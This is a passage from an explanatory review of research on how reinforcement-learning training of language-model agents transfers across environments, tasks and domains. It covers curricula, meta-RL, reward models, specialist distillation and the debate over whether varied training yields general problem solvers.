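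An agent can evidently learn quick reactions that work well in one environment and fail in the next. But the models trained without reasoning were also tested without it, so the experiment doesn't show whether reasoning during training taught something that transfers, or whether an unfamiliar environment requires more thought during the test.

### Harder tasks, sequences and mixtures

Transfer is much easier when the environment stays the same and only the difficulty changes. Xi and colleagues split each environment's tasks into easy and hard ones, according to how often the 7B model solved them. Training on the easy WebShop tasks raised the model's score on the hard ones from 17.4% to 77.5%, close to the 81.4% it reached by training on the hard tasks. The commands and pages were the same, so the model could reuse what it had learned about the interface and the shop.

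SearchQA was an exception. Training on its easy questions raised the score on the hard ones only from 10.4% to 21.1%, and training on the hard questions themselves raised it only to 27.0%. The hard questions probably require facts or searches that an agent doesn't learn by practicing with the interface.

The paper recommends training on easy tasks before hard ones. This order gave the best overall score in five of the ten combinations of model and environment. In WebShop, however, the 7B model scored 83.0% with this order and 86.5% after training on an unsorted mixture.

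They also trained models in one environment after another. A 7B model that moved from WebShop to TextCraft reached 82.5% in TextCraft, slightly more than a model trained only there, and its WebShop score fell only from 86.5% to 86.3%. Training in all five environments in turn worked about as well as training on a mixture, though models forgot more of ALFWorld and SearchQA over the longer sequences. The low forgetting fits the earlier evidence that a model keeps old skills better when it learns from its own attempts.

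Training in a later environment can weaken skills gained from an earlier one. Training on TextCraft raised the agent's score on WebShop, which it had not trained on, to 38.3%, but further training on BabyAI lowered that score to 23.0%. Developers who train agents on many environments therefore also have to consider which ones interfere with skills they want to keep.

### Simulated work and the habit of submitting

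Corecraft, which Mehta and colleagues describe, is more elaborate than any of these environments. It simulates customer support at a computer shop and has 23 tools and more than 2,500 records of customers, orders, products and policies. Experts wrote a list of requirements for each task, and the reward was the share of them that the agent's final response met, as judged by another language model.

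The researchers trained GLM 4.6, a 357-billion-parameter model, on 1,000 tasks. Its success rate on 150 held-out tasks rose from 25.4% to 36.8%, counting only responses that met every requirement. It also improved on outside tests:

| Outside test | Before (%) | After (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL Parallel (several tool calls at once) | 91.0 | 95.5 | +4.5 |
| BFCL Simple (single tool calls) | 91.5 | 93.5 | +2.0 |
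| τ²-Bench Retail (customer service) | 68.7 | 76.1 | +7.4 |
| Toolathlon (long tasks in 32 applications) | 18.8 | 25.6 | +6.8 |

The retail test is close to the training, since both involve looking up orders and applying a shop's rules. Toolathlon is a stronger test of transfer because its tasks include managing servers and marking coursework. Much of the improvement on Toolathlon was in reliability. Over three runs of its 108 tasks, the number solved at least once rose from 32 to 38, and the number solved every time rose from 10 to 19.

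All six authors work for Surge AI, which built Corecraft as one of its training environments, so the company has a commercial interest in the result. A workshop abstract for *Corecraft* (Mehta, 2026) attributes the transfer to varied and difficult tasks, expert scoring and realistic workflows. The full paper says only that the results are consistent with this, and leaves the comparison with simpler versions of the environment to future work. The results show that training in Corecraft helped on other tests, but they don't show that its realism was the reason.

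Part of what transfers can be as basic as submitting an answer. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to write programs with a formal proof that they meet a specification for every possible input. The agent submits a program, reads which parts of the proof failed, and revises it. In the repair tasks, it gets a correct program and writes only the proof annotations, the intermediate facts that the verifier needs.

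An honest partial proof earns between 0 and 1, a complete one earns between 2 and 3, and never submitting anything earns −1.5. Submitting is therefore always better than giving up, as long as the agent doesn't cheat. The trained agents then worked on three sets of problems from outside the training data. Verus, which checks programs in the language Rust, was a new verifier as well. The figures are percentages:

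| Problems | Solved before | Solved after | Ended with no submission before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny, code and proof | 67.9 | 92.4 | 8.4 |
| Nagini, code and proof | 40.7 | 54.4 | 11.0 |
| Verus, code and proof | 17.2 | 36.6 | 2.2 |
| Dafny, repair | 54.5 | 70.0 | 8.2 |
| Nagini, repair | 23.1 | 36.4 | 5.1 |
| Verus, repair | 9.5 | 13.1 | 13.1 |

After training, every attempt ended with a submission. The last column therefore gives an upper limit on how much of each gain the habit of always submitting can explain by itself. It explains at most 2.2 of the 19.4 points gained on Verus code, but could account for the whole gain on Verus repair. The Verus repair gain and the two Nagini gains are not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

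On Verus code, the share of turns that the environment couldn't read as a valid action rose from 51% to 70%, and 91% of attempts reached the turn limit. The agent still solved twice as many problems, because the programs it submitted properly were correct much more often. It seems to have carried over knowledge of how to construct a proof while struggling with the syntax of the new language.

The agent's persistence also changed with training. Its successful repairs took more submissions on average in Dafny (3.5, up from 2.0) but fewer in Nagini (3.1, down from 6.0). An agent can improve by learning to keep trying or by learning to succeed sooner, so the number of attempts alone isn't a good measure of conduct.

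### Learning how to study

Some researchers train agents to acquire knowledge they lack. In *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning*, Kong, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave a 35-billion-parameter model problems from mathematics textbooks. The model could read the book's table of contents, search for keywords and open sections, but the solutions to the exercises were missing. Another model judged the finished proofs.

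RL raised the share of correct proofs from 51.5% to 79.5%. On probability and statistics, which the training left out, the share rose from 56.8% to 86.7%. Kong and colleagues also tested both models without a book to find out how much of the gain came from better study. The untrained model scored 55.7% without the book, so having the book lowered its score by 4.2 points. The trained model scored 71.7% without it, so the book raised its score by 7.8 points. Of the 28-point gain, 16 points came from better unaided mathematics and 12 from better use of the book.

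When only correct proofs earned a reward, the share of attempts that used the book fell from 36.9% to 6.7%, even as accuracy rose to 74.9%. The model was learning to write proofs without it, much as the model trained on logic puzzles stopped backtracking. The full method adds a bonus for correct proofs in which the model consulted the book, and gives less credit to turns with useless searches. With both changes, the model used the book in 58.4% of attempts.

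Outside mathematics, the gains were small. BrowseComp-Plus tests finding information through repeated searches, and CL-bench tests learning from material in the prompt. The agent used neither the textbooks nor their search tools here. The scores are percentages:

| Training | BrowseComp-Plus | CL-bench, all | Applying knowledge | Applying rules | Following procedures | Discovery and simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
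| None | 50.2 | 14.8 | 14.5 | 16.3 | 16.6 | 7.5 |
| Proofs without a book | 48.6 | 16.2 | 18.4 | 15.6 | 15.5 | 12.6 |
| Proofs with a book | 51.9 | 17.1 | 19.0 | 17.5 | 15.9 | 12.6 |

Practice with a book improved retrieval by 1.7 points, while practice without one lowered it by 1.6. On CL-bench, the model that practised without a book also achieved most of the gain, so learning to study explains only part of that gain.

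Every kind of proof training the researchers tried made the model slightly worse at following procedures, by at most 1.7 points. They suggest this is because proof training rewards any valid derivation, whereas a procedure requires the model to carry out prescribed steps exactly. An agent might therefore become better at finding a company's refund policy but slightly worse at following it.

### Rewarding what an agent learns along the way

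Meta-reinforcement learning trains an agent to learn quickly from its own experience in a new environment. In *RL²*, an influential version, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) let a small neural network play several episodes in the same environment, such as one maze, and kept its memory from one episode to the next. They trained it to maximize its total reward across those episodes. Training changed the network's weights slowly over many mazes, while its memory adapted quickly to the current one.

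*Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that exploration is worthwhile when an agent is trained on its total reward across episodes, because exploring early can raise its score in the remaining ones. In a maze where the target stays in place, the best plan is to search efficiently for it in the first episode and go straight to it in the next. A language model can use its prompt as memory, so it can adapt without changing its weights.

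*Connect the Dots* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) applied this to a game in which an agent crosses a frozen lake without falling into holes. The four moves are called A, B, C and D, and their directions change at random between environments. After each task, the agent writes a note about what it has learned, which becomes part of the next prompt. Each action gets credit for the average reward of the current task and all later ones in the sequence.

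To illustrate the effect of this credit with invented numbers, suppose that trying out the moves lowers the chance of success on the first of four tasks from 45% to 35% but raises it on the other three from 45% to 75%. Ordinary RL on single tasks would discourage the experiment because it lowers the success rate on the first task by 10 points. The new method encourages it because the average success rate over the whole sequence is (35 + 3 × 75) / 4 = 65% with the experiment and 45% without it.

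Training raised Qwen3-8B's average reward from 0.18 to 0.45 on the first task and from 0.28 to 0.76 on the fourth. The model became better at the game in general, and it also learned more from playing, since its improvement from the first task to the fourth grew from 0.10 to 0.31.

The model also did better in two environments it had not trained in, a game of combining elements and a simulated computer terminal. The training was supposed to teach it to improve from one task to the next, but in the terminal it did no better on later tasks than on earlier ones. Chen and colleagues note this and think the terminal tasks in a sequence had too little in common. When the model repeated the same terminal task, its later attempts improved.

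*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes training Qwen3-4B on up to three attempts at the same task, with a written reflection after each failure. The resulting model beat one trained with ordinary RL by 11 points in Sokoban, 14 in Minesweeper and 19 in WebShop, and did better on harder and unfamiliar tasks. Both methods used the same number of attempts per update, so the difference didn't come from extra practice.

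An agent can fail to adapt because it gathers too little information or because it doesn't use what it has. *LatentGym* (Mittal, Castellani and colleagues, 2026) separates these causes with a number-guessing game. Each task asks for a number between 1 and 1,000, and the answers in a sequence come from the same small set. The researchers had one agent play the first few tasks and another continue from its record, using agents trained either on whole sequences or on single tasks. Replacing the single-task agent with the sequence-trained one for the later tasks raised the reward on those tasks by 13% to 30%. Making the same replacement for the earlier tasks raised the later reward by only 1% to 17%, so in this game training on sequences mainly improved how the agent used experience.

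Mittal and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B on sequences of tasks from three games and tested it on a fourth, holding out each of the four games in turn. On average, total reward was 14% higher than the untrained model's. In number guessing, it rose from 2.97 to 3.57, but the trained agent still did slightly worse on the last task than on the first. The untrained model got much worse over the sequence, so training may have helped the agent cope with a growing record without teaching it to find the pattern. The researchers didn't run this test on an agent trained on single tasks from the same three games, so it's unclear how much of the gain depends on training across sequences.

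## Whether training on enough varied tasks produces a general problem solver

The agents in the controlled studies trained in one to five environments and gained little outside them. The leading laboratories train in far more, about a million by Lambert's estimate, and are betting that this variety will lead to broader gains. The argument is that a model that learns to complete enough different scored tasks will be able to work on almost anything, including tasks that no program can score.

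Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made this argument in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei compared RL with the early history of pretraining. GPT-1 learned from a narrow range of literary text and was poor at predicting other kinds. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web and began to do tasks it had not been specifically trained on. For example, given a list of house sizes and prices, it would continue the pattern, in effect fitting a line through the points. Amodei thinks RL is on the same path, from competition mathematics to code to many other tasks. On this view, the purpose of building another environment is to make training more varied, whatever skill it teaches.

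The companies have bet heavily on this approach. According to estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which Lambert reproduces, post-training, including RL, grew from 5% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined computing in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026, while pretraining fell from 67% to 7%.

If the bet is right, transfer should grow with the variety of training environments. Amodei expects narrow training to generalise poorly, so weak transfer from a single environment doesn't refute the bet. A laboratory could test it by training copies of a model in 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 environments, with the same total number of attempts, then testing each copy on a kind of task missing from all three sets.

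The comparison with pretraining is loose, though. GPT-2 was more than ten times as large as GPT-1, so more varied training data wasn't the only change. A big enough collection of environments can also produce good scores without any transfer. A model trained in a million environments may be good at bookkeeping because some of them involved bookkeeping.

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, takes developers' spending as a sign that they expect weak generalisation. An industry builds environments that teach models to use a browser or make financial models in Excel, and he argues this would be pointless if models could soon learn such skills on the job. One reply is that teaching a skill once is more efficient than having every user's copy learn it again. Patel accepts this for common tools but thinks most jobs depend on skills specific to one workplace. His example is a biologist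 deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. A developer could easily train a model to do this, but the next laboratory prepares its slides differently. The spending is also consistent with developers expecting broad generalisation, because an Excel environment is worth having either to teach Excel or to make the training tasks more varied.

### Work that nobody can repeat

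The main objection in Patel's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026) is that a training task must be repeatable as well as checkable. A thousand agents can each work on an identical copy of a software project, but they can't all try the same checkout on Amazon, which would detect and block them. Developers can build imitations of shops and email programs, but this takes a lot of labour. Winning a court case, building a business or getting a candidate elected can't be copied at all. The result may take months or years, and nobody can rerun a court case with one argument changed.

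Repetition matters because small improvements take many attempts to detect. Suppose a move raises the chance of success from 50% to 55%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, an experimenter needs about 1,600 attempts with the move and as many without it. Agents can make that many attempts at a programming task in an afternoon, but a lawyer can't try the same case 3,200 times. A believer in the bet could answer that the attempts needn't all come from one case. If the move is general, such as checking a claim before relying on it, the evidence can come from thousands of unrelated tasks that do repeat. So the objection is strongest for skills that only one line of work can teach.

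Patel's main evidence is that models have improved more slowly at operating a computer through its screen than at coding, although success is easy to check in both. This is suggestive, but Patel also mentions other causes. Models see fewer good images than text in pretraining, and an hour of video takes up about a million tokens. Good problem-solving habits won't help an agent read the screen correctly, because that is an execution skill.

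The lag has also been shrinking. In the interview, Amodei recalled scores on OSWorld, a test of computer use, rising from about 15% to between 65% and 70% in 15 months. OpenAI says its later model, GPT-6 Astra, can inspect data directly in professional software. Patel expected rapid progress once AI could write convincing imitations of common programs, so the improvement is consistent with his argument, but it doesn't confirm it unless developers reveal how much their models practiced on such imitations.

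### From short tasks to long ones

Patel also doubts that training on short tasks prepares a model for long ones. He cites Amodei's explanation that models do worse with very long inputs because developers may train them on shorter ones. If short training doesn't carry over to long inputs, Patel asks, how would office tasks prepare an agent to build a company? He admits that he may be reading too much into the remark, and he probably is, because Amodei was talking about how much text a model can handle at once, not about keeping a plan going for months. Zhang and colleagues' harness experiments show that a model can improve on much longer tasks while each call still receives only a short input.

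Catching and repairing mistakes matters much more on long tasks than on short ones. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and never notices an error, completes 100 steps in a row 37% of the time and 1,000 steps almost never. If it catches and repairs nine errors out of ten, its effective error rate per step drops from 1% to 0.1%, and it completes 100 steps 90% of the time and 1,000 steps 37% of the time. A habit of catching errors would bring this benefit to unfamiliar tasks only if the agent could still recognise errors there.

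Amodei regards long inputs as an engineering problem and proposes training on longer ones. That may well work, but the model would then be practicing on long inputs directly instead of transferring skills from shorter ones. It would also get less practice, since a task that takes a hundred times as much computing can be attempted only a hundredth as many times on the same computing budget.

Patel nevertheless accepts that the more general kinds of learning, such as reasoning strategies and metacognitive behaviours, do carry over. He thinks RL with checkable rewards is producing agents that can work out how to approach an unfamiliar problem, try different strategies and keep going after a setback. This is a judgement about current models, not an experimental result. But he doubts that such habits can replace experience of a particular job. He expects models to need a way of absorbing that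 experience into their weights, while Amodei thinks a long enough prompt may provide most of it. Amodei notes that a million tokens would take a person days or weeks to read.

### From checkable answers to open-ended ones

The bet also depends on skills carrying over from tasks with checkable answers to tasks without them. Amodei told Patel that substantial generalisation of this kind is already visible, but he gave no figures. He still had doubts about work such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR, or writing a novel.

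In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested a modest version of this step. Earlier comparisons had usually changed both the prompts and the source of the reward, so nobody could tell which one mattered. Yin and colleagues varied them separately, training Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts at a time with the same RL method and settings. The prompts were competition mathematics, web questions from many subjects, or ordinary chat requests. The reward came either from checking the final answer or from a reward model, which is a network trained on human preferences to score the whole response without seeing a correct answer.

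The last two columns below measure open-ended conversation. In both tests, another language model compares each response with one from a GPT-4 model, and the score is roughly the percentage of comparisons won:

| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | AIME | HumanEval (programming) | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Checked answer | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
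| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions | Checked answer | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web questions | Reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

The gains in mathematics and programming hardly depended on the prompts or the reward. On both MATH500 and HumanEval, the chat-trained model came within a point of the model trained on mathematics problems with checked answers, although only 4.4% of the chat prompts concerned mathematics or statistics. The mathematics-trained model scored slightly higher on AIME, the hardest test.

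In conversation, by contrast, the reward model helped, and it helped more when the prompts allowed responses to differ in more than the final answer. Adding more checkable questions did not have the same effect. General-Reasoner-4B, which other researchers trained from the same base on 46 times as many web questions, scored only 30.3 on AlpacaEval 2.

Yin and colleagues conclude that open-ended gains require a reward model. Their own table shows a large gain without one, since checked mathematics alone raised the Arena-Hard score from 26.5 to 64.2. The results for other starting models suggest what happened. The last column gives the gain from checked mathematics as a share of the gain from chat with a reward model:

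| Starting model | Arena-Hard before | After checked mathematics | After chat with a reward model | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 26.5 | 64.2 | 79.4 | 71% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 45.6 | 69.0 | 85.1 | 59% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 26.0 | 27.2 | 45.9 | 6% |

The two Qwen models were base models. Before training, a quarter of the 4B model's Arena-Hard responses ran to the length limit, compared with 3% after training on mathematics with checked answers. Learning to finish an answer helps in any subject. The Llama model had already learned to hold a conversation, and training on mathematics added almost nothing to that ability. It also improved less in mathematics, gaining 3.2 points on MATH500 against 8.2 for the smaller Qwen model, so it had less to carry over.

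Some of the gain in mathematics may come from the same general improvement. Trained on only about 1,000 chat prompts, the 4B model reached 83.5% on HumanEval and made nearly two thirds of its eventual gain on MATH500. Yin and colleagues found few formatting errors on MATH500 even before training, and they attribute the gains to better reasoning. But they counted responses that got stuck repeating themselves as reasoning errors, so part of the improvement could again come from the model learning to finish its responses.

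The chat-trained model's lead in conversation is real, but its size is uncertain. Its lead over the model trained on checked mathematics fell from 31 to 13 points on AlpacaEval 2 when Gemini 3.8 Flash judged the responses instead of Qwen2-72B-Instruct. Reward models and judges also both approximate human preferences, so training with a reward model is much like practising for the judge. Conversation is also very different from a task like planning a mission to Mars. The largest model had 8 billion parameters, and the experiments covered only single responses without extended reasoning, not long agent tasks.

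Within those limits, the results are evidence against betting on automatically checked tasks alone. Amodei's version of the bet also includes tasks with subjective rewards, and combining the two kinds worked well here. A model trained on half mathematics and half chat, with the reward model scoring both, reached 78.6% on MATH500 and 76.6% on Arena-Hard. OpenAI's trait study also supports including subjective rewards, since its gains in honesty came from scoring conversations for honesty.

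### Why laboratories train specialists

Several laboratories now train separate specialists and combine them afterwards. If practice in every domain helped all the others, one might expect them to train a single model on everything at once instead. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes replacing the previous model's mixed RL stage entirely with the specialist method. Lambert traces the method to Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash and lists NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra and the latest GPT models among those trained this way. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve specialists, in subjects from mathematics and code to safety and knowing when not to answer.

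The method is called multi-teacher on-policy distillation, and it works as follows:

1. The developer makes a copy of one model for each domain and trains each copy there, usually by SFT and then RL.
2. A student, often the original model, receives a prompt and writes its own answer.
3. The specialist for that domain reads the answer and, at every token, gives the probabilities it would have assigned to the next one.
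4. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the specialist's, and the process repeats with new prompts.

Suppose that at some point in an answer the student gives "so" a probability of 80% and "wait" 20%, while the specialist gives them 40% and 60%. The KL divergence of the student from the specialist is 0.8 × ln(0.8 / 0.4) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.6) = 0.33, and reducing it makes the student more likely to write "wait" at that point. The student can therefore learn when to check its work from the correction of a single token, whereas ordinary RL gives only one reward per attempt and needs many attempts to teach the same thing.

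Plain distillation can lose most of what the specialist models learned. Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Consolidate*, trained six specialists from a 35-billion-parameter model, for work including image perception, general reasoning and business tasks with tools. Plain distillation recovered only 30.0% of the specialists' average gain over the student, and it lowered the student's score on the business tasks from 72.9 to 69.3.

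Their fuller recipe recovered 97.0%. It starts from an average of the weights of the student and all the specialists, which brings the student's word choices closer to the specialists'. The student then practises on problems that a specialist solves and the original student doesn't, with every specialist given equal weight. A frozen copy of the starting point serves as another teacher to limit forgetting, and a short final stage trains the student on whatever still lags behind. The percentages represent small differences in scores, since the specialists' average gain was only 3.6 points.

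Domains can interfere with one another even when they share useful habits, so the use of specialists doesn't prove that transfer has failed. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a "see-saw effect", in which improving one domain makes another worse. It describes this effect when specialists' weights are averaged or a model is fine-tuned on one domain after another, so it is only indirect evidence about mixed RL. Some specialists also differ in style rather than subject. DeepSeek trained separate versions for different levels of reasoning effort, each with its own length penalty, and a single answer can't satisfy all of those penalties.

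Convenience is another likely reason for training specialists separately. *No Pain, More Gain* (2026) points out that mixed RL combines domains that differ in their data, their rewards and how long an attempt takes. A mathematics answer might take a minute and a software task an hour. With specialists, each team can choose its own settings and redo its own part without affecting the rest.

Direct comparisons don't show that mixing domains is generally harmful. In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), a Qwen 4B model trained by mixed RL on four tasks averaged 47.7, while the four specialists averaged 44.7 on their own tasks. Cheng and colleagues also found little interference among six domains. Liang and colleagues' combined student beat the perception specialist at perception, 62.9 to 61.6, possibly because it benefited slightly from the other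 teachers. A better test would measure each specialist in every other specialist's domain before combining them, because any gains or losses there would be direct evidence of transfer.

### What success in a specialist field can show

Supporters of the bet can also point to general-purpose models that do well in fields with their own specialised software. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) reports that the models designed proteins using reasoning and code. In one experiment, GPT-6.2 worked out shapes for small proteins meant to attach to five targets in the body. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reports in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* that a partner company made and tested 322 designs, of which 35 (10.9%) attached to their target. The original paper on RFdiffusion,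 a specialised design program, had reported 19%.

On a computer-scored test of building a protein around a given fragment, an unreleased OpenAI model succeeded 43.7% of the time, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion on its three-dimensional designs. *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (oaoage, 2026) adds that 18 of the 35 designs that bound their intended target were for the same target, and that OpenAI acknowledges memorisation may have affected some of the computer-scored tests.

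These results are impressive for general-purpose models, and they could come from transfer. A model that had learned geometry, programming and biochemistry separately might combine them to design a protein, much as Yuan and colleagues' model applied what it had learned on strings to a number game. To design the protein that targets a receptor called IL-7Rα, the model first proposed how the two molecules might fit together. It then wrote and ran code to explore shapes and sequences that would allow this, which looks like a general strategy.

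But the same behaviour could come from direct practice. OpenAI hasn't disclosed which environments it used to train these models, and they may have included protein design. It had earlier worked with Retro Biosciences to build GPT-4b micro, a language model trained on protein sequences and information about their evolution and function. Pretraining could also have supplied published structures and descriptions of design methods. GPT-6.2 scored 0.57 at ranking mutations by their effect on a protein's stability, and GPT-5.6 scored 0.41, but this comparison doesn't help much because pretraining, model size and RL may all have changed between the two.

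Where a model's ability to design proteins came from matters a great deal for predicting how it will do in a field for which nobody has built an RL environment, though a biologist who just wants a protein may not care. A laboratory could find out by removing every protein task from the RL mix, training otherwise as usual, and testing the model on protein design before and after the RL training.
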